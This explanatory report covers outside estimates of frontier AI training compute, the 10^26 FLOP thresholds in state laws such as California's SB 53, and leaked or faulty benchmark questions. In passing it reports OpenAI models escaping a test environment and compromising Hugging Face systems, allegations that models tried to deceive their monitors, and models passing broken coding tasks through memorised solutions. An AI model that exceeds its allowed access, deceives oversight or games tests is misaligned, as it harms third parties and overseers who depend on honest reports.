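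Extrapolating from earlier models overestimated GPT-5's training compute. Each numbered GPT model had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, and *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer, says that continuing the trend would have meant about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5's pretraining. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had turned to scaling up the later stages of training. GPT-4.5 had used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, or around 2 × 10^26 FLOP based on Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, so the extrapolation was at least five times too high. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's conclusion covers only the final training run, and it thinks GPT-5's whole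 development, including experiments, probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 had.

Estimates of Grok 4's training compute differ over how much reinforcement learning added. xAI indicated at launch that Grok 4 had as much pretraining as Grok 3, which xAI trained on 100,000 H100s. Running those chips for three months at 40 percent utilisation comes to about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI also suggested that it had put as much compute into reinforcement learning as into pretraining. If it meant an equal number of operations, the total doubles to 6.2 × 10^26. If it meant equal chip time, the total is nearer 4 × 10^26, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which uses the chips at perhaps a third of the utilisation of pretraining. Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10^26 made Grok 4 the largest training run in its data, but it warns that the estimate relies largely on xAI's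 often vague public statements. All of these totals are above 10^26, so the disagreement could not change Grok 4's legal status.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder and the company's chief architect, made the same point on X that day and added that many of the models had used considerably less.

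Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the fullest account of his argument on compute. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research. He still considered compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

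Neither of them gave a total for any model or named the models below 10^26. A claim about "most" of a year's releases also counts the small models. Anthropic put four models of increasing size, from Haiku 5.5 to Fable 5.2, through the later stages of training together, and most of such a family could be below 10^26 while the largest was above it. backslashN took the statement to cover mostly Anthropic's frontier models. Nesov replied that the wording was narrower, and that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could have exceeded 10^26.

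They did not give an accounting method either. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the totals include reinforcement learning. That leaves open whether the totals include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which the EU's guidelines count. Nesov suspects that Anthropic makes some new models by continuing to pretrain older ones. If so, the totals also depend on whether the company includes the compute from the earlier training.

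The disclosure that capable models can stay below 10^26 matters legally because several US states' laws use that figure as a threshold. It also supports Anthropic's policy position. 机器之心 reports that the company had argued since June 2026 for lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25. That is no reason to think the disclosure false, but outsiders can't check it against records.

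### Where Nesov's estimate went wrong

After the disclosure, Nesov cut his guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4.x models by a factor of about four and worked out which of his assumptions might have been responsible:

| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation of the chips | 0.6 to 0.7 | about 0.4 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
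| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chips | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |

The formula C ≈ 6 × r × P² reproduces both of his totals. The first set of assumptions gives 6 × 120 × (6.5 × 10^11)², or 3.0 × 10^26. The second gives 6 × 60 × (4.5 × 10^11)², or 7.3 × 10^25. Halving the tokens per parameter cuts the total in half, and the smaller model cuts it by about half again because the formula squares model size.

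Utilisation affects the total by changing the estimated size of the model, which Nesov had fitted to Anthropic's prices and profit margins. If the chips that serve the model do less useful work per second than he had assumed, the same cost per token corresponds to a smaller model. The ratio of parameters to utilisation stays nearly the same, at about 1,000 billion before and 1,125 billion after, as one would expect if the price fixes that ratio. Since training compute depends on the square of the model's size, overestimating utilisation by 50% would overstate the compute by a factor of more than two.

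Converting chip counts into operations requires knowing the number format. Chips run 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed of 8-bit, so a 16-bit training run with a quarter of the operations of an 8-bit run needs half as many chips over the same period. Even someone who knew that Anthropic had used 25,000 H100s for three months would have estimated twice the actual number of operations if they had assumed the 8-bit format.

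The assumption about tokens was the least secure. Meta trained its dense Llama 3.1 405B on about 40 tokens per parameter. A ratio of 120 allows for a sparse model needing about three times as many, but a developer could choose quite a different ratio without outsiders knowing.

Nesov's new numbers are also guesses. Anthropic gave only an upper limit, which may not apply to these models. If it does, he needed to cut his estimate by a factor of three, and many combinations of assumptions would produce that cut. He considered explaining the whole gap by halving the model's size, but its price would then have implied a utilisation of only about 0.3, so he preferred several smaller changes. He also cut his forecast for a large 2027 model from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27.

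### Do the errors lean one way?

Epoch AI's intervals extend by the same factor in both directions, as if high and low errors were equally likely. When Epoch tested its benchmark method, the estimate was too high for DeepSeek-V2 and too low for the largest Llama 3 model. But estimates for secret models have mostly been corrected downwards. Mollick's figure, the extrapolation to GPT-5 and Nesov's guess for Opus were all too high, and Kaplan says public estimates for Claude are typically too high.

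These cases are not a random sample, because they came to light partly through Anthropic's choice to speak and concern only a few companies. Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with what Anthropic said about the model. Epoch's figure for Opus 4 remains untested because the disclosure covered models released in 2026. Even so, there are good reasons to expect outside estimates to be too high when algorithms improve quickly.

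Estimates based on benchmark scores can be too high because newer models need less compute to reach the same scores, which is why Epoch AI left out Gemini 2.0 Pro. Nesov guesses that the pretraining methods that arrived in 2026 improved compute efficiency about threefold. If so, a curve fitted to older models would overestimate compute by the same factor, making b about 0.48 in the earlier formula. With the random error of the "Confident" grade, a model with half the threshold compute would then appear above the threshold 73 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for an unbiased estimate.

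Spending can mislead analysts even more. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's compute spending at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. At Clark's price of $104 million for a run of 10^26, the quarter's spending would pay for more than 90 such runs, so most of it must have gone to other uses. Epoch AI found from press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to final training runs and serving customers. When an algorithm reduces the compute needed for training, a company can use the chips it saves to run more experiments or serve more customers. Its spending and stock of chips then keep growing while its largest run grows slowly or even shrinks. An analyst who assumes that the largest run takes a constant share will overestimate its size by more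 each year.

Since September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has provided estimates of how much compute each of five leading developers uses for research, training and inference (running finished models). This breakdown should reduce the bias in estimates based on chip stocks, though analysts still have to divide each developer's training compute among several models.

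Outside estimates can also be too low because of what they omit. A calculation from parameters and pretraining tokens leaves out reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic data, both of which have grown. An outsider could therefore overestimate a model's pretraining compute and still underestimate the total compute that counts under the law. On the evidence so far, estimates based on money, chip stocks or old benchmark curves are probably too high for recent models, while those based on known parameters and data have no such tendency for the stages they cover.

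### A check on the developer's word

Despite these errors, an outside estimate is often the only check on what a developer reports about itself. The developer may have a reason to report a low number to avoid regulatory duties, or to suggest a high one to impress investors.

Chip counts can sometimes rule out a secret training run. Even at full 8-bit speed, 5,000 H100s could perform only about 7.7 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, so a company with that many or fewer could not have trained a model requiring 10^26 operations in that time. A large chip count is much weaker evidence that a run took place, because a company with 100,000 H100s may have used most of them for something else. Even so, a high estimate for a company that has reported nothing gives a regulator grounds to ask for records.

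Outside estimates are also open to correction, unlike a company's bare statement. Epoch AI keeps notes on how it reached each entry and asks readers to report mistakes. Nesov could trace his error because he had written down his assumptions about utilisation and tokens. Anthropic gave no inputs for its statement that "most models used less than 10^26", so nobody can trace an error in it the same way.

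In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to report how it allocates its compute and plans to give independent evaluators access to internal data comparable to the access its own risk assessment teams have. The allocation figures would help outsiders correct estimates based on spending. They would not reveal the total compute used for any one model, but evaluators with access to the internal data could check it.

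## The 10^26 line in California, New York and Illinois

American legislators set their threshold ten times as high as the EU's, using a number from a federal executive order. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models were large enough for developers to report to the government. Until the secretary decided, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The interim threshold of 10^26 was well above the compute used to train the models of the day. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about a fifth of that amount. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's legislators had already borrowed the figure.

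### How the number reached state law

California lawmakers first used the 10^26 line in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. By Jack Clark's estimate, a run of 10^26 operations cost about $104 million in 2024, so the two tests set nearly the same threshold. The bill would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold by regulation and would have adjusted the dollar amounts for inflation.

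Wiener's next bill, SB 53, lost that flexibility. In July 2025 it still let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" through rulemaking, according to a California State Assembly analysis. By September legislators had removed that power to satisfy opponents, according to a later Assembly analysis. They had also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. The compute threshold was meant to serve until someone found a better number, but changing it now requires a vote of the legislature.

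SB 53 covers only developers, so it also drops a possible source of independent records. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that SB 1047 placed duties on companies that supply computing power as well as on developers.

### What SB 53 counts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. SB 53 gives developers almost no other guidance, and its definitions lack the formulas, list of exclusions and 30 percent margin in the European Commission's guidelines.

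The short statutory text is clearer than the EU guidelines on some points. A developer must count the computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes generating the model's attempts at tasks as well as updating its parameters. The EU guidelines leave open whether generating those attempts counts. If a developer builds a new model by continuing to train an old one, the old model's training run also appears to count under the statutory text.

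It is less clear whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and 3 × 10^25 to generate private training text. The EU would count both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. California's definition lists what the total must include but doesn't say the list is complete, so a developer could defend either including or excluding the synthetic data. The choice of method can also matter. If the two methods differed as much as they did for Llama 3.1 405B, a model measured at 9 × 10^25 by one would measure between 9.9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26 by the other.

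The legislature defined the developer separately from the model. A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on it. A small company that fine-tunes somebody else's very large model therefore does not count as a frontier developer. The definition also leaves a gap like the one in the EU's rules. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer.

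### Who owes what

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.

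A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, summarise its risk assessments at each release, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. O'Melveny, a law firm, puts the penalty for large frontier developers at up to $1 million per violation.

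Revenue is much easier to establish than training compute, but the revenue test lags. A company whose revenue grows from $400 million in one year to $2 billion in the next does not count as "large" until the year after that.

SB 53 depends on a compute figure but requires developers to disclose little about compute. The transparency report must give the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. Developers also do not have to notify the state when a model crosses the threshold, although they would have to notify the European Commission. Each company calculates its own figure, and if the result is below 10^26, it does not have to show anyone the calculation. New York's earlier AI rule, which Bommasani and colleagues cite for its "null compliance", also relied on companies' own assessments.

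### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act ended up much like California's law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million, which would have included capable student models that took little compute to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it to resemble California's law, with the same $500 million revenue test. Developers must publish how they manage severe risks. According to CSIS, they must report an incident within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days.

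Illinois had joined them by October 2026, when the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compared the three states. All three had passed laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by California's. The shared threshold lets companies do one calculation for all three states. But a model wrongly placed below 10^26 in one state will probably be placed below it in the others too, so having three laws gives little extra protection against such mistakes.

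### Why SB 53 did not reach the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI models acted outside their test environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules.

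It is easy to assume that the compute line was to blame. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, gives the state's position as being that the incident did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". That phrase could refer to the size of the model or to the seriousness of the event. The second reading is more natural, and the text of the law supports it. The legislature recognised four kinds of critical safety incident:

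- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

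A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Nothing reported about July comes near either threshold, and no injuries were reported. A developer can therefore completely lose control of a model without having to report it.

Only the clause on deception is open to argument. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since accused OpenAI of developing models that try to deceive the systems monitoring them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*), which is close to the statutory wording. But to apply the clause to the events of July, the state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

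It is unclear whether the models were above the compute line. OpenAI said they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to KQED, but it has not published the training compute of either. If a model was below 10^26, OpenAI had no duty to report an incident involving it, however much harm it did, because SB 53 only encourages such reports. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the line, but a model becomes a frontier model only once its training has used that much compute. An unreleased model could therefore fall outside the definition for part of its training and qualify later.

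An unreleased model isn't automatically exempt, since California's incident report form must ask whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI also seems to accept that SB 53 applies to it. When a watchdog group accused it in February 2026 of violating the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, the company replied that it believed it was in compliance, Fortune (2026) reported.

The definition of an incident was therefore enough to keep the July event outside the reporting rules. The state has not publicly blamed the compute threshold, which may have made no difference. With the same definition, a threshold of 10^25 would not have led to a report either.

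The proposed remedies would keep the 10^26 threshold. Wiener told Pho that vetoing SB 1047 was a mistake, but that bill used the same threshold. It differed in defining an incident more broadly, so that a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour could count if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. According to Constantin, OpenAI asked California in August to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security and expose its confidential information. That would change when the duties begin and what counts as serious.

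In November Bonta sued OpenAI under laws that have no compute threshold. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. Such general laws can apply to a developer of any size, but they work after the event, and the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

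### California's reviews of its own law

Two days after Bonta filed the suit, Newsom's office published a review by the state's Government Operations Agency, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the review's main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's development. It would expand incident reporting, and it could order an emergency shutdown or cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

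The recommendations that the governor's office lists do not include a new compute figure, but the proposal for baseline standards could affect the 10^26 line more than a new figure would. If legislators applied those standards to every AI company, as the announcement puts it, developers below 10^26 would have duties too. An error in counting compute would then have smaller consequences, because the line would only separate lighter duties from heavier ones.

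The job of reviewing the number itself belongs to another body. In *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, which SB 53 created, the legislature told the Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department can only recommend. It must take five things into account:

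- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, aligning with any federal definition that suits the law's purposes;
- the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will cover it;
- how simple that is to determine;
- whether outsiders can verify it.

A compute threshold gives fairly good advance notice because developers plan large training runs months ahead, although later reinforcement learning can push a model over the threshold unexpectedly. It also looks simple to apply, apart from the question of how to treat synthetic data. It is hard for outsiders to verify because their compute estimates for secret models are so uncertain. Requiring developers to publish their compute totals and how they calculated them would help without changing the threshold, though outsiders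 would still need access to records to verify a total.

The timing of the review is unfortunate because commenters could not address two later events. The California Department of Technology said it would consider only comments received before 1 June 2026. The Hugging Face incident came the following month, and Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute came in December. The department may still take account of both when it assesses recent developments.

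### The proposal to lower the line to 10^25

Anthropic was already uneasy about the compute threshold when it endorsed SB 53, before the bill became law, and listed it among the things to build on. In June 2026 it proposed a different rule in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rule would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic added that dangerous models might come to need less compute, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

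The duties would be much heavier than California's. Governments could block a release, and penalties would be tied to global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he argued that a cutoff at 10^25 would burden smaller companies and independent developers, while the richest laboratories could easily absorb the cost. The compute figure, considered alone, supports his argument, because at Clark's price a run of 10^25 cost about $10 million in 2024, which a modest startup could raise.

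But Anthropic's test also requires a company to pass a threshold for either revenue or research spending, and a startup that spends $10 million on a training run is far from meeting either. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of US state and local government relations, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup meeting the revenue threshold. That is true of most startups, but the same article calls Anthropic a startup. A young company with no revenue could also meet the research threshold by spending over $1 billion a year of its investors' money.

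The outcome also depends on whether legislators adopt the whole proposal or only its compute figure. The table applies three rules to hypothetical developers, assuming that all their revenue comes from AI. "Basic" means the duties that SB 53 places on every frontier developer, and "full" means the duties of a large frontier developer.

| Largest model (FLOP) | Revenue | AI research spending | SB 53 today | SB 53 with only the line cut to 10^25 | Anthropic's proposal |
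|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | $50 million | $100 million | None | Basic | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^25 | None | $1.5 billion | None | Basic | Covered |
| 6 × 10^25 | $5 billion | $4 billion | None | Full | Covered |
| 3 × 10^26 | $50 million | $800 million | Basic | Basic | Not covered |
| 3 × 10^26 | $5 billion | $4 billion | Full | Full | Covered |

Sacks's objection fails against Anthropic's proposal in the first row, but it would hold against a bill that only changed the exponent in SB 53. That bill would bring in small developers, because California's basic duties have no revenue test. In the fourth row, Anthropic's rule would exempt a company that SB 53 now covers, because the company has trained a very large model but falls short of both of the proposal's size tests.

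Sacks could reply that rules for large companies still affect small ones, for instance if a covered developer stops releasing models that startups build on. That is possible, but it is a different complaint from saying that the rule covers startups. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a similar worry from one expert, who thought OpenAI's request could hinder its competitors. The worry is stronger in that case because OpenAI was asking for additions to a law whose basic duties apply regardless of revenue.

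Sacks's other premise was that leading models use around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed cutoff. Four days later, Anthropic reported that most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. Those models used less than ten times the proposed cutoff, and a 10^26 threshold would not cover them.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic's rule would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. This list is probably too short, because Amazon and Microsoft also train large models and spend heavily on AI research, but it supports Anthropic's claim that the rule is aimed at very large companies.

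The proposal would create a new measurement problem. SB 53 uses a company's total revenue, which accountants already report, whereas Anthropic would count only "AI-derived" revenue. The two are nearly the same for a company that sells access to a chatbot, but if a company sells advertising and uses AI to choose which advertisements people see, someone has to decide how much of its revenue came from AI. The test on research spending should settle most such cases, since these companies are likely to spend well over $1 billion on AI.

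### Missed models and doubtful counts

A lower line would not fix every failure of the present one, though its supporters sometimes speak as if it would. It would help with models that SB 53 misses even when everyone agrees on their compute. If a large developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the model falls below the line however accurately the developer measures the compute. Because the duties attach to frontier models, the developer need not publish a transparency report for this model or report incidents involving it, even if another model makes the company a large frontier developer. The legislature anticipated something like this, writing in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and that more legislation might then be necessary.

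A lower threshold helps less with models whose compute count is in doubt. Some of that doubt is legal: the developer in the earlier example knows that it used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^25 for synthetic data, but not whether to add them. With a threshold of 10^25, that model would be above it either way, but the same question would arise for smaller models, such as one that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and 3 × 10^24 for synthetic data.

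The remaining doubt is among outsiders, and it would move in the same way. Epoch AI estimates Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, a figure it gives its least certain grade. If the error follows a bell curve, as assumed earlier, the chance that the true value is above 10^26 is 58 percent, and the chance that it is above 10^25 is about 90 percent. Outsiders could therefore be more confident about the largest models but would have to argue about the next size down. Epoch AI's list already had 22 doubtful cases near 10^25 in mid-2025. Anthropic's size tests would remove the ones from smaller companies, and developers' records could settle most of the argument about the rest.

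## Benchmark scores: leaked questions and wrong answer keys

If legislators replace the compute threshold with one based on capability, they will need test scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a standard way of scoring the answers. Outsiders can rerun it, but if the questions were in the model's training data, or the answer key is wrong, every rerun will give roughly the same wrong score.

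### How leaks and faults move a score

Let a be a model's true accuracy, meaning the share of questions it would get right without having seen them. Let k be the share of questions that leaked into its training data, and m its accuracy on those. Then

observed score = (1 − k)a + km

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.60, a fifth of the questions leaked, and the model gets 95 percent of the leaked ones right. Its score is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.67, so a rule with a threshold of 0.65 would wrongly cover it. The inflation is k(m − a), where k is the share of questions leaked, m is the accuracy on leaked questions, and a is the true accuracy. Here it is 0.07. With these accuracies, a leak of one question in seven is enough to raise the score to 0.65.

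Leaked questions raise scores, but faulty questions usually lower them. Suppose a model's true accuracy is a, the answer key rejects correct answers on a share f of the questions, and the model never happens to match the wrong key. Its score is then (1 − f)a. If 10 percent of the questions are faulty, a model with a true accuracy of 0.70 scores 0.63, and a rule covering models that score 0.70 or higher would miss it. Even a perfect model could score no more than 0.90 on that test.

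| True accuracy | Score with 20% of questions leaked (m = 0.95) | Score with 10% of questions faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Leaked questions raise the scores of weak models most, because a strong model would have answered most of those questions correctly anyway. Strong models lose the most points when the answer key is wrong.

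Both errors bias the score, and on a long test this bias can easily exceed random error. With 500 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 0.60 has about a 1 percent chance of scoring above 0.65 by luck. With the leak in the example, the chance of scoring above 0.65 is over 80 percent.

### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case is a coding benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024 to correct an older one, SWE-bench. The tasks come from bug reports in 12 public Python projects. A model is given the project's code and a bug report and must write a fix. It passes if the fix satisfies the hidden tests that accompanied the original human fix and breaks nothing that worked before. Engineers reviewed 1,699 of the SWE-bench tasks, with three assigned to each, and OpenAI kept 500.

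In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the benchmark's problems are invalid. They had checked 40 of the 85 problems that none of the top five systems could solve, and judged 14 invalid. They rated the risk of contamination as high because the projects and their discussions are public and AI developers train on such material.

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent).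 In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the bug report. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the problem description left out. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that OpenAI picked because they were hard. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4 percent of all 500, still well above Brand and Denain's estimate. If no model could pass them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6 percent. But a co-creator of SWE-bench put the top score at 93.9 percent in a forum comment reproduced on Brian Lovin's website. A model with that score must have passed at least 51 of the 82. Some of those passes may be good guesses about a project's conventions, and others may come from memorized solutions.

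OpenAI found evidence that models had memorized benchmark tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description did not specify, and in its written reasoning GPT-5.2 identified roughly which software release had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models across 15 turns per problem to see what they remembered. Because GPT-5 had the solutions, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. GPT-5.2 produced one exact fix from a snippet of the description, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a task and its solution from the ID number alone.

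These probes establish exposure, but they don't measure k or m, so nobody can subtract the inflation from the published scores. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results and advised other developers to switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation after auditing the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that investigators working with AI agents judged 200 tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. By then, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If the engineers were right, the leading model had passed at least 105 broken tasks. One reason is that some tests check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this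 as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks.

SWE-bench Verified also has lenient tests. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR reports that maintainers it recruited from three of the 12 projects reviewed model-written fixes and would have rejected many that had passed the tests. The benchmark therefore contains errors in both directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out for any particular model.

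Epoch AI still runs the test. Its *SWE-bench Verified* labels the test "Flawed" but also repeats the old estimate of 5 to 10 percent. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes each project's later history so that a model can't look up the human fix, but these steps don't help if the model learned the fix in training.

### A fresh copy of an old test

The SWE-bench audit could not measure how much leaks had raised the scores. An earlier experiment made this possible for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021, by creating an unleaked test for comparison. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write a matching set of problems, GSM1k, and kept it private.

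The writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones needing the same number of steps. Other workers solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out any problem where the answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed the reviews. The team then trimmed the set to 1,205 to match the sizes of GSM8K's answers.

They also checked that the two sets were equally hard. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models trained on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets.

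The worst-affected models scored 8 percent lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Scores fell for Phi and Mistral models of almost every size, and models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to drop further, as one would expect if they had partly memorised it. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, hardly dropped. Their developers may have filtered the data better, but Zhang and colleagues lean towards another explanation, that strong models had learned enough arithmetic to solve the problems without having seen them. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

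The formula gives the same result, since inflation shrinks to zero as a approaches m. Leaks still matter for frontier models, because a regulator would set a threshold on a test that the leading models often fail, and leaks inflate scores most on such tests.

### Checking the answer key

MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was for years the standard measure of a model's general knowledge. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each subject. They estimated that 6.49 percent of all MMLU questions were faulty, but the rate varied widely by subject. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, often because the wrong answer was marked as correct.

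Ten leading models scored between 0.55 and 0.60 on the full virology sample and between 0.86 and 0.93 on the questions without errors. A threshold of 0.65 on the full sample would have missed all ten. Removing the flawed questions also changed the ranking, with the largest Llama 3.1 model rising from 16th to joint first. These are mostly textbook questions and don't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon, but the results do show that a benchmark's average error rate is a poor guide to the error rate in the subject a safety rule covers.

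Harder tests are more difficult to mark correctly. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could confirm only 668 of the 2,500 expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam as they stood. They repaired 1,143 and left the remaining 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

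The size of that correction deserves some caution. Human experts made the final decisions, but the reviewers used leading models' answers as one sign that a key might be wrong, so the revised key could favour the answers that models tend to give. Many of the researchers work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the hard questions in an ageing benchmark provide most of the useful information, because easy ones are more likely to have leaked. OpenAI's audits suggest a problem with relying on hard questions, because a question that nobody can pass due to a wrong answer key looks the same as a very hard one. Broken questions therefore collect in the part of the test that still seems informative.

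### How researchers look for leaks

The oldest method of finding leaked questions is to search the training data for strings of text that also appear in the test. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models because developers keep the data private. Even when the data is available, the search misses reworded questions.

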